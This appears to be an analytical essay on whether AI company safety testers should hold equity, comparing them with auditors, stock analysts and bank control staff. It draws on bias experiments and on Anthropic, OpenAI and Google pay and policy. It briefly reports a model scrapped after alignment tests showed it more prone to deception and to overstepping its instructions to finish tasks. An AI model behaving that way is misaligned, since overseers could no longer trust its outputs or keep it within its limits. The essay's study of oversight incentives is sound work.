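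The ban leaves the other main conflict in place, because the company still pays the accounting firm. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the SEC also wanted the law to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress left this out. The ban on shareholdings covers every auditor of a listed American company, so researchers cannot compare them with similar auditors who are exempt. The ban's wide acceptance shows that regulators consider it sensible and practical, but it does not show how much bias the ban prevents.

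The rules for stock analysts deal with bonuses instead. Analysts at investment banks publish advice on whether to buy a company's shares. In the 1990s many earned more if they helped their bank win business from the companies they wrote about, and a harsh report could lose that business. In April 2003 ten large firms settled with American regulators for about $1.4 billion. The firms agreed not to base analysts' pay on investment banking revenue or let investment bankers influence it.

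This resembles the rule for control staff and has a similar gap. The settlement allowed a firm to consider its overall results when setting the research budget, so a good year for investment banking could still bring analysts more money.

Researchers who compared analysts' advice before and after the settlement found fewer recommendations to buy afterwards. Before the settlement, analysts were more likely to recommend a company's shares if their bank did business with it. That difference disappeared, but these analysts were still reluctant to tell investors to sell. Separating the pay seems to have done more to reduce open favouritism than to encourage unwelcome opinions.

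The reforms also had unwanted effects. Recommendations overall became less informative, partly because many firms replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one and put far more companies in the middle category. Investment banking had helped pay for research, and some researchers found that analysts covered fewer companies after the reforms. A bank that separates its control staff's pay from business results has to find the money for them elsewhere, or it may end up with fewer checkers, even if they are more independent.

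The change in pay was only one of several reforms. The settlement also kept bankers and analysts apart in their daily work, and other new rules required more disclosure. The reforms came soon after technology shares collapsed, when analysts had good reason to be less optimistic however they were paid.

### Biased judgement on a fixed fee

Separating a checker's pay removes a financial reason to be lenient, but it may not change the checker's loyalties. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied this in three experiments.

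The first involved 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five accounting cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that they were the company's external auditor, and the rest that they worked for an outside investor. The first group accepted the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second. None of the auditors stood to gain anything from their answers. The two groups' own valuations differed less, and that difference was not statistically significant.

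In the second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a fictitious company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of finance and accounting professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

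Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed $9, some a commission that depended on the sale price, and some a small fee with the hope of more work from the client. The differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. Even the agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring their client and could lose the $3, gave private estimates biased towards the client.

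The form of pay may still make a difference. There were only about nine agents for each combination of pay and role, too few to detect a moderate effect. The sums were small, and no one risked a lawsuit or a ruined career. Cole and colleagues paid real loan officers in different ways and found that pay did change the officers' ratings of risk.

The third experiment paid every agent the fixed $9 and varied how well they knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and others spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents again valued the company higher than buyers' agents did, at $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million. The bias was smaller among agents who never met their clients, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

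The agents knew they might be biased, but badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were actually $4.2 million below the professors' valuation. In the third, 57% of agents bet their estimates were within $1.5 million of that valuation, but only 25% were. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the underlying process "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

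Another explanation is that the agents wanted their private estimates to match the advice they had already given. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but think it would affect working professionals even more. A risk officer who has approved a desk's trades for two years has a similar reason to keep believing those trades are safe.

Paying for accuracy appears to have worked better in Gujarat than in the laboratory, possibly because the errors were of different kinds. Many of Gujarat's auditors were reporting numbers they had not measured, and they could stop once they had an incentive to. The agents in the experiments had no true number to report, and most of them probably thought they were being fair. A risk officer who values a bond that rarely trades is more like the agents. For that officer, a fixed salary may help less than working apart from the traders, or having the bond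 revalued by a colleague who has never dealt with the trading desk.

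## How are AI safety testers paid now?

AI companies pay safety testers much like other technical staff, with a salary and equity in the company whose models they test. Banks must separate control staff's pay from the results of the business they check, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published any such rule for testers. The sums can also be much larger than in banking. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its employees held options and stock units worth an average of about $44 million each, although a typical tester probably has much less.

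### Who makes a safety-testing call?

A safety-testing call is a judgement, based on tests, that affects whether a company trains a model further, releases it, restricts it or delays it. Some employees run the tests, others interpret the results and write the risk report, and executives decide what to do.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, one group of the company's testers tries to find the full extent of what its Claude models can do, especially in cybersecurity and national security. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, describes the later steps. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff comment on the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether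 the assessment is adequate and whether to change any plans for training or release.

They must tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors. They need approval from both only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create.

Anthropic's policy already says that an outside organisation reviewing a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in the company, nor may the individual reviewers or their superiors. Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the Trust asks for one or if Anthropic heavily redacts a report on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The policy has no similar condition for the employees who run the tests and draft the report, or for the two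 people who approve it.

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff report on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as the laboratory's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold in tests. OpenAI and Google may have changed some of these details since then.

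In the formula for a checker's personal cost (H × p × d), p is therefore highest for the executives and fairly high for the people who write the risk report. Someone who runs one test among dozens has less influence, but can use it in ways that are hard for managers to see. Testers have to try different instructions and tools to get a model to show what it can do. If a tester gives up after a day and reports that the model failed, a reader of the report cannot easily tell that the model would have succeeded after a week.

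### Equity in job advertisements

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have generally offered equity for safety roles in the same standard wording they use for other technical roles. Anthropic lists equity as part of the package for full-time employees, and OpenAI's job advertisements add "offers equity" after the salary. When OpenAI looked for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, it advertised $555,000 a year plus equity. Google's US job advertisements usually offer a bonus as well as equity.

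The advertisements don't state the number of shares or what a bonus depends on. They are good evidence that safety staff are eligible for equity like everyone else, but a tester might still receive more or less than an engineer of the same rank.

### Why the $44 million average misleads

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that staff had options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) on about 1.77 billion shares and stock units (which turn into shares when they vest) for another 1.03 billion. At $83 each, these shares come to $232.5 billion, an average of about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

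The cost of exercising the options makes little difference to this average. Employees pay an average of $2.91 a share, or about $5.2 billion in total, which is only $1 million per employee. Recent recruits probably pay more per share, because companies normally set the exercise price at the value of a share on the day they grant the option.

Tax takes a much larger share. A California employee who pays the top rates loses roughly half the value of a stock unit when it vests.

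None of the stock units in the calculation had met their service condition by the day of the listing, and an employee who leaves before meeting it normally loses them. They make up about $85 billion of the total. Excluding the stock units and subtracting the cost of exercising the options lowers the average to about $27 million before tax. Some of the options may not have vested either.

The awards are also very unevenly spread. At least 400 early recruits were in line to be worth $100 million or more (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*). If those 400 averaged $300 million each in awards, they would hold $120 billion of the pool, and the average for everyone else would be about $23 million, including unvested stock units. Former employees may also hold some of the options.

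But the calculation could also understate what employees hold, because it covers only options and stock units and leaves out any shares they already own outright. The prospectus gives totals for the whole company, not by job, so readers can't work out from it what a safety tester holds.

### When Anthropic's staff can sell

Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, as Fore explained. They must wait longer to sell the rest.

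The full timetable also covers other shareholders. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) listed four batches of between 303 million and 353 million shares that become available for sale between 15 December and 2 February. About 1.7 billion more follow two trading days after the annual results, and the rest become available over the following year.

Suppose a tester has $10 million of vested shares and the price stays flat. The tester could have sold $1 million on the first day and can sell another $3.5 million after the results, which leaves $5.5 million tied to the share price for longer.

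The tester may also be unable to sell their shares just after finding a dangerous capability. American law forbids employees from trading on important information that the public does not have, so if the finding was serious enough to affect the share price, the tester would generally have to keep the shares until the company disclosed it.

### OpenAI: share awards and buybacks

The clearest public figures on OpenAI's pay come from the accounts of its British subsidiary, which employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Share awards made up £168 million of this, about two-thirds, and wages and salaries made up £87.3 million. The average per employee was about £1.5 million in share awards and £794,000 in wages and salaries.

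These are averages for an office that does both sales and research, so they don't show what any safety testers there earn. The £168 million is an accounting cost and may differ greatly from what employees eventually get for the shares. Still, the figures show that equity can be the larger part of ordinary pay at an AI company, whereas the European Banking Authority wants banks to pay control staff mostly in fixed salary.

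OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so its employees mostly have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. By June 2026 it had completed at least eight sales in five years, which brought employees more than $9 billion (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). In August it bought back another $7 billion of shares from current and former employees (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*).

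A tester can use these sales to reduce H, but OpenAI decides when they happen and who may take part. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had dropped rules that let it treat former employees worse than current ones in such sales. Until then, a tester thinking of resigning had to consider whether they would ever be able to sell their shares.

### Google: one model among many products

Google DeepMind's testers receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which also makes money from search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing. A delay to one AI model should therefore affect Alphabet's share price less than it would affect Anthropic's. Moody's was also one business within a larger company when it belonged to Dun & Bradstreet. Alphabet's shares trade publicly, so a tester can sell vested shares more easily than an OpenAI employee can.

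However, Google owns about 14% of Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). At the listing price, that stake was worth about $210 billion. Alphabet was worth less than Apple, the most valuable listed company at $5.12 trillion, so the stake must have made up at least 4% of Alphabet's value. If a tester at Google DeepMind delayed a model and its customers moved to Claude, Alphabet would recover a little of the loss through Anthropic. But if the tester's finding made investors worry about advanced AI in general, Alphabet's shares and its stake in Anthropic could both lose value.

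### A tester with $10 million in shares

Suppose a tester at Anthropic has $10 million in shares and finds that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the company accepts the finding, it will delay the release.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of d, the fall in the share price. Dina reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and EconoTimes reported $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which implies about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. If a one-month delay cost the company a full month's revenue, it would lose only about 0.4% of its $1.5 trillion value. The true loss should be smaller, because customers would keep paying for the existing models.

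For d to reach 5%, investors would have to value the company at $75 billion less. They might do this if they expected competitors to take a lasting lead, or expected the same danger to delay every later model.

| Who makes the finding, and what follows | Holding (H) | Chance it changes the decision (p) | Fall in share price (d) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester who runs one of many tests; short delay | $10 million | 5% | 0.4% | $2,000 |
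| Main author of the risk report; short delay | $10 million | 50% | 0.4% | $20,000 |
| Main author; lasting setback | $10 million | 50% | 5% | $250,000 |
| Main author who has sold 45% of the shares; lasting setback | $5.5 million | 50% | 5% | $137,500 |
| Officer with the final say; lasting setback | $10 million | 100% | 5% | $500,000 |
| Main author at Google, with Alphabet shares; lasting setback | $10 million | 50% | 0.5% | $25,000 |

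The Google row is based on the assumption that AI models account for a tenth of Alphabet's value and that this tenth falls by 5%. An investor who thinks Google's search business depends on its AI would choose a share above a tenth.

The cost of a short delay is small next to a salary like the $555,000 that OpenAI advertised. If the setback is lasting, the report's main author would expect to lose more than the chief risk officer in the earlier banking example, whose advice to stop property lending had an expected cost of €139,400. That officer was among the most senior people in a large bank, while the author of a risk report may be several levels below the top of an AI company.

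Keeping quiet could also lose the tester money. If it brought a 5% chance of a disaster that halved the share price before the tester could sell, the expected loss would also be $250,000, which would cancel out the cost to the main author of reporting a lasting setback. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely the tester thinks the danger is to come to light, and how soon.

The share price also moves a great deal for other reasons. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 the next, according to MarketWatch. That fall reduced a $10 million holding to about $7.9 million, a far bigger change than the 5% in the example. Swings like this make it hard for a tester to predict how much a finding will reduce the value of their shares, and for a researcher to measure the effect afterwards.

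The people who make the final decision can have much more money at stake. Each of Anthropic's seven founders, including Amodei, had shares worth about $19.9 billion at the listing price, so a 0.4% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $80 million. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce each founder's personal loss to about $16 million.

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So an executive with billions of dollars in shares can still choose to delay a release. But Amodei made this decision publicly and as a top executive, so it is weak evidence of how a tester with shares would interpret an ambiguous result.

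### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit terms

Equity can also make it expensive for an employee to resign over a safety concern and then talk about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024.

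A tester whose equity has vested should be able to speak freely after leaving, but OpenAI's terms removed that protection. According to the New York Times, Kokotajlo refused to sign them and expected to lose about $1.7 million, which he said was most of his family's wealth.

After the report in Vox, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo did not have to give up the money, but he had expected to lose it when he made his decision.

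Kokotajlo complained about how OpenAI used its safety procedures, but he did not say that anyone had altered a test result to protect their equity. He told the New York Times that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had tried out an early version of GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board had approved it. If a company doesn't wait for approval, even an honest test result may come too late to affect its decision.

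Anthropic's current policy rules out agreements that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It also commits the company to protecting staff who report breaches of the policy. It doesn't mention the unvested equity that employees give up when they leave.

### Jacob Coxon's unvested shares

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. He had been there for four months, and equity began to vest only after six, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He left with none and said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

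Mills did not report how much he gave up. To see the possible scale, suppose a new employee has an $8 million award that vests evenly over four years, with nothing paid before six months. The first payment is $1 million, so someone who resigns after four months gives up the full $8 million. Someone who resigns after two years keeps $4 million and gives up the rest. OpenAI ended its six-month wait in December 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, so a new recruit who leaves within six months now loses less.

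Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, so he could gain if his warning drove customers from Anthropic to OpenAI, or lose if it frightened investors away from both companies. Even so, his willingness to give up the Anthropic award is good evidence that he believed what he said.

He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead companies to cut corners, such as by skipping steps in their oversight. His resignation is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's testers had skewed their results.

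Both men became known because they were willing to risk the money. An employee who stayed another two months to collect the first shares, or who signed OpenAI's agreement and kept quiet, would have attracted no attention, so these two cases cannot show how often equity keeps people from leaving or speaking. To find out whether equity affects test results, a researcher would need testers who hold no shares to repeat the same tests on the same models, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat.

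## Should AI safety testers hold company equity?

AI companies should probably pay their safety testers in cash instead of equity. This would remove a financial reason to play down dangerous results, and it would cost a company like Anthropic very little. The strongest objection is that people may take a warning more seriously when its author loses money by giving it. Neither side can point to a case in which equity changed a safety-testing decision, so both rely on reasoning about incentives and evidence from other professions.

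### Adam Scholl's proposal

Adam Scholl, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in an online post, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), that AI companies could avoid a conflict of interest simply by paying "risk evaluators" in cash. He observed that nearly all staff at these companies, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, receive a large part of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so the people whose job is to warn of danger risk losing huge sums if they do. The term "risk evaluators" covers more people than safety testers, because company leaders also judge how much risk to accept.

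One practical objection is that AI companies pay in equity because they are short of cash. A commenter under Scholl's post put the pay of a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large AI company at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand such employees would cost roughly $600 million a year, but only a small fraction of them test for dangers. For 100 testers, it would cost about $57 million, about what Anthropic took in every seven or eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. Pay has probably risen since 2024, but even if the cost were ten times as high, it would equal about three days' revenue.

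Deciding who counts as a tester is harder. Many employees contribute to a safety-testing decision, though a company that can't list the people responsible for those decisions has a problem beyond pay. An engineer might also not want to move into testing if it meant giving up future equity. Engineers who did move would keep their existing shares, so paying them only in cash from then on would leave much of the conflict of interest in place.

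### Is a warning more believable if it costs money?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered Scholl with the best objection he knew of. If testers own as much equity as everyone else, they lose money when they report something that hurts the company, so their warning is a "costly signal", one that people believe because nobody would send it lightly. He added that it helps if testers are ordinary employees, because colleagues then feel some loyalty to them and are less likely to see them as members of a rival "AI safety" tribe.

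A hypothetical example shows both the strength and the drawback of this argument. Suppose testers examine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Testers paid in cash catch most of the dangerous models but raise many false alarms, while testers with equity warn only when they are very sure.

| | Testers paid in cash | Testers with equity |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about dangerous models | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
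| False alarms about safe models | 90 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 50% | 77% |
| Dangerous models passed as safe | 10 | 40 |

Warnings from testers with equity are more credible than warnings from testers paid in cash, as Greenblatt said. But testers with equity let through four times as many dangerous models, and their reassurances are less credible, since 4.3% of the models they pass are dangerous, compared with 1.2% for testers paid in cash. A company that wants to release a model needs a reassurance far more often than a warning.

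Equity could still be better if managers ignored too many warnings from testers paid in cash. If managers acted on half of those warnings, they would stop 45 dangerous models. If they acted on 90% of the warnings from testers with equity, they would stop 54. On these figures, equity is better only if managers are more than 1.5 times as likely to act on a warning from a tester with equity. Greenblatt saw it as a key question how much of the problem comes from testers failing to give warnings and how much from others failing to respect them.

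Scholl thought the objection was backwards. In his view, a tester should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then take the action it has already chosen for that level of risk. If the company's response depends on how loyal the tester seems, or on how much they lost by giving the warning, its way of managing risk is broken. Greenblatt agreed, but didn't expect companies to reach that ideal and thought it would be tricky to choose the right actions in advance.

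Later events support Greenblatt's pessimism. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. When the policy fixes fewer actions in advance, more depends on whether testers can persuade their managers, but managers with more discretion also have a greater need for an unbiased estimate of the risks.

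Outsiders may find a warning less believable if the person giving it owns shares in the company. Jacob Coxon's warning was credible partly because he had given up his Anthropic equity and partly because he no longer had a stake in the company. A tester paid in cash has no such stake, and can still show that a warning is sincere by giving up a well-paid job.

According to Mills, Coxon also wrote that the fear of extinction among AI developers was "not a marketing stunt". Some people suspect that talk of dangerous AI helps to sell it. An outsider who can't tell whether a warning will raise or lower the share price can't tell whether it cost its author money. Colleagues usually can tell, so Greenblatt's signal should work best inside the company.

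His point about tribes has become more relevant too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some prominent figures in AI safety openly broke with Anthropic before it went public, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. Employees might distrust a tester who seemed to side with the critics. But a tester without shares can still work and eat lunch with everyone else. That closeness has its own risks, since Moore and colleagues found weak evidence that advisers who never met their clients were less biased.

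Greenblatt concluded that, given what he knew of actual AI companies, they should ideally pay risk evaluators in cash. He thought the case for equity would be pretty good if every tester were incorruptible and completely altruistic, although giving up money would be a weaker signal from someone known not to care about it.

### Why Joe Carlsmith accepted equity

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to decide whether to hold company equity when he left a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He isn't strictly a safety tester, but his job also involves judgements that could be commercially inconvenient. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he acknowledged that equity might make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt Anthropic's business. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company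 or see its shares lose value.

Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity at all. Carlsmith replied that he considered the conflict of interest real, and that refusing the equity would remove much of it. His best guess was still that he should accept it for now, keep thinking, and perhaps give it up later if his role or the wider situation changed.

One reason was how much good he could do by giving the money away. He thought many people with similar altruistic aims should be glad, on balance, that some Anthropic employees had not refused their equity, though this depends on how much those employees give and to whom. His other, more personal reasons were security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and helping his family. These are all reasons to put up with the conflict if its effect on judgement is small, but they don't show that equity improves a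 tester's judgement.

Giving shares away doesn't remove the conflict for someone who cares about the recipients. One Anthropic employee has written that the company matches equity donations, and that for later recruits the match is one for one on up to a quarter of their equity. A tester with $10 million in shares might pledge $2.5 million on those terms, so that charities expect $5 million. If the share price then fell by 5%, the tester would lose $375,000 and the charities $250,000. Without the pledge, the tester would have lost $500,000 and the charities nothing. The pledge therefore gives a tester who cares as much about the charities as about their own wealth more to lose from an adverse finding.

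#### Lower pay and the supply of testers

Carlsmith was also unsure which general rule would be best. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay comparable to their colleagues'. It could also pay safety staff substantially less, or leave contracts unchanged and expect safety staff to turn down their equity. He warned that lower pay would make safety work less attractive than work on making models more powerful. It would be most likely to deter researchers who care somewhat about safety but also about money, and he thought this might describe many strong AI researchers.

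Scholl proposed changing the form of pay, not cutting it, so this warning applies only if the cash falls short. That may depend on the share price. If a company gives an engineer $600,000 in shares and a tester $600,000 in cash, and the shares then rise tenfold, the engineer has $6 million. The tester may feel cheated and ask to move to engineering. The company can't promise to make up the difference without tying the tester's pay to the share price again.

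This would have been a serious problem at Anthropic in its early years, when its value was growing very fast. It matters less for someone who joins now, because a company already worth more than $1 trillion is less likely to grow tenfold, and recruits can compare its listed shares with cash fairly easily. Shares can also fall: Nolan reported that Anthropic's market value dropped from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion nine days later. Over those nine days, a tester paid in cash would have done much better than one waiting for shares to vest.

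#### Salary, standing and belief

A tester without equity can still be biased. Carlsmith noted that employees may keep quiet to protect a cash salary or avoid annoying people. In his post he also worried that working at an AI company would change his views, because people absorb the opinions of those around them. Another Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought such social pressures were far stronger than the effect of shares, and could not remember ever thinking about the value of their equity when arguing for something that would cost the company money.

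That is useful testimony, but people are poor judges of their own bias, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments were.

Other accounts from the field suggest that belief can distort judgement as much as money. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote that he had once played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. He called this "motivated reasoning" in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many safety researchers feel trapped in a race and fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. A tester who believes this may look for reasons to approve a release even on a fixed salary.

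These are good reasons not to expect too much from cash pay, but weak reasons to keep equity, because equity makes some of the other pressures worse. A tester who has only a salary and is dismissed loses a few months' pay before finding another job. A tester with $5 million in unvested shares loses those as well, and so has far more reason to avoid annoying people.

### Would shares make a tester more careful?

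Equity could also make testers more careful. If a dangerous model ruined the company, their shares would be worthless, so they would want to find the danger first. One commenter on Scholl's proposal worried that people who get their money up front would no longer have a personal interest in how the future turns out.

Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI have made a broader claim that would support this argument. They have said that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time (Fortune, 2026). If that were always true, a tester could serve both safety and the share price.

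A tester's finding matters most when the company has to choose between safety and a release. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions to complete a task.

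Whether equity gives a tester a financial reason to report a danger depends on how much the tester would lose by reporting it compared with staying silent. The tester in the earlier example holds $10 million in shares. If the tester's report decides what the company does, then on the same assumptions as before, reporting costs the tester $40,000 when it leads to a short delay and $500,000 when it leads to a lasting setback.

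| What may happen if the tester stays silent | Chance | Fall in price while the tester holds the shares | Expected cost of silence | Equity favours, if reporting means a short delay | Equity favours, if reporting means a lasting setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model soon fails in public and ruins the company | 20% | 100% | $2,000,000 | Reporting | Reporting |
| The model does great harm, mostly to outsiders | 20% | 10% | $200,000 | Reporting | Silence |
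| The model causes a catastrophe far larger than the company | 2% | 100% | $200,000 | Reporting | Silence |
| The harm appears after the tester has sold every share | 20% | 0% | $0 | Silence | Silence |

Equity favours reporting when

q × L > d

Here q is the chance of a disaster, L is the fraction by which the disaster would cut the share price while the tester still holds the shares, and d is the fraction by which the report would cut the price. A larger holding strengthens the incentive but doesn't change its direction.

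The argument for equity is strong when a danger is likely, threatens the company itself, and will soon come to light. It also holds for many lesser dangers if they are cheap to fix, because a tester with shares would accept a short delay to avoid even a small chance of a scandal. It fails mainly when an honest finding would cost the company a lot of money.

People outside the company may bear most of the harm its models cause. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, the victims would lose far more than the shareholders. The company might pay damages and lose some customers but survive, and investigators might never find out which model the attacker had used.

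Even if the company fails, a shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth. A catastrophe that did $30 trillion of damage would cost the world about twenty times Anthropic's value when it went public. A 2% chance of such a catastrophe is an expected loss of $600 billion to the world, but only $200,000 to the tester in the table. The same commenter pointed out that American banking law before the 1930s had made bankers personally liable for losses when their banks failed. Under the usual rule, called double liability, shareholders could lose their investment and then have to pay up to the face value of their shares as well, which raised the limit on their losses without removing it.

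Anthropic's employees can sell nearly half their stock within months of the listing, but a dangerous capability may take years to cause harm. Making testers wait longer to sell would give them more reason to care about disasters that happen years later, but it would also expose them for longer to any fall in the share price that their own findings cause.

Some testers fear that a model could kill everyone. Owning company shares gives them almost no extra reason to be careful, since they would die too. But it does give them a financial reason to doubt evidence that a model is that dangerous.

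### The limits of the bank comparison

Banking rules are an imperfect guide for AI companies, because a large bank has many business lines and an AI company may depend on a few models. Separating a risk officer's pay from the results of one desk works because those results have little effect on the bank as a whole. In the earlier example, the bank's profit fell by only 0.5% when a small desk's profit halved.

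An AI company might expect half its profit to come from its next model. If a tester's finding halved what the model earned, the company's profit would fall by 25%, fifty times as much as in the bank example. A rule that only stopped the company from basing the tester's bonus on sales of that model would achieve very little, because the value of the tester's shares would also depend heavily on those sales. Alphabet is more like the bank than Anthropic or OpenAI is, because it depends less on any one model.

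A senior tester at a company with few products is therefore closer to a bank's chief risk officer, who checks every business line at once. Banking rules are least convincing for that officer. They also don't lead to Scholl's conclusion, because in the EU and Britain they require part of the bonus to be in shares or similar instruments. An AI company that copied those rules could give its senior testers a great deal of equity.

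The American ban on auditors owning shares in the companies they audit is a better precedent than banking rules. Moody's is a closer parallel than a bank because it depended almost entirely on ratings after it listed on the stock market. Its ratings then became more generous, which resembles what critics fear at AI companies, although one listing is weak evidence.

Poor judgement is also harder to detect at an AI company than at a bank. A bank makes thousands of loans, learns within a few years which ones went bad, and can compare its officers' records. An AI company releases a handful of major models a year, and if it holds one back on a tester's advice, it may never learn whether the tester was right. It would therefore struggle to notice a biased tester, which makes it more important to avoid creating the bias.

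### Do the leaders' shares matter more?

Testers' pay may seem minor when the people who make the final decision own so much more of the company. Carlsmith observed that leaders have outsized equity and influence. Anthropic's founders also keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Even an unbiased tester may be unable to stop a release that the founders want.

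OpenAI's board crisis shows that people without equity may have little power. In November 2023 the board, whose independent directors held no equity, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker recounted that Altman was back four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The employees' shares may have been one motive for the revolt, but loyalty to Altman and anger at the board could also explain it. The dispute was not about a safety-testing decision, and a board with clear test results to show might have done better.

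The leaders' incentives are probably more important than the testers', but both matter. Suppose testers report 70% of real dangers and leaders act on half of those reports, so the company deals with 35% of the dangers. If paying testers in cash led them to report 90%, the company would deal with 45%. If leaders instead acted on 90% of the reports, it would deal with 63%. Both changes together would raise the figure to 81%. Leaders cannot act on a danger that no one has reported, and if testers and leaders both own shares, they will tend to err in the same direction.

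Testers' pay is also much easier to change than a founder's. A company can offer a new tester a larger salary and no shares, but it can't easily replace a founder's $19.9 billion in shares with cash.

Leaders with large holdings sometimes make decisions that cost their companies money. In reply to Calvin's criticisms, Amodei listed costly things Anthropic had done for safety, including strict filters against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these had come at substantial cost, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the decision. The list shows that equity doesn't rule out caution, but we can't tell from it how much more cautious the same people would have been without shares. Amodei was also defending the company's record, so he had every reason to choose its best examples.

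### Has equity ever changed a safety-testing call?

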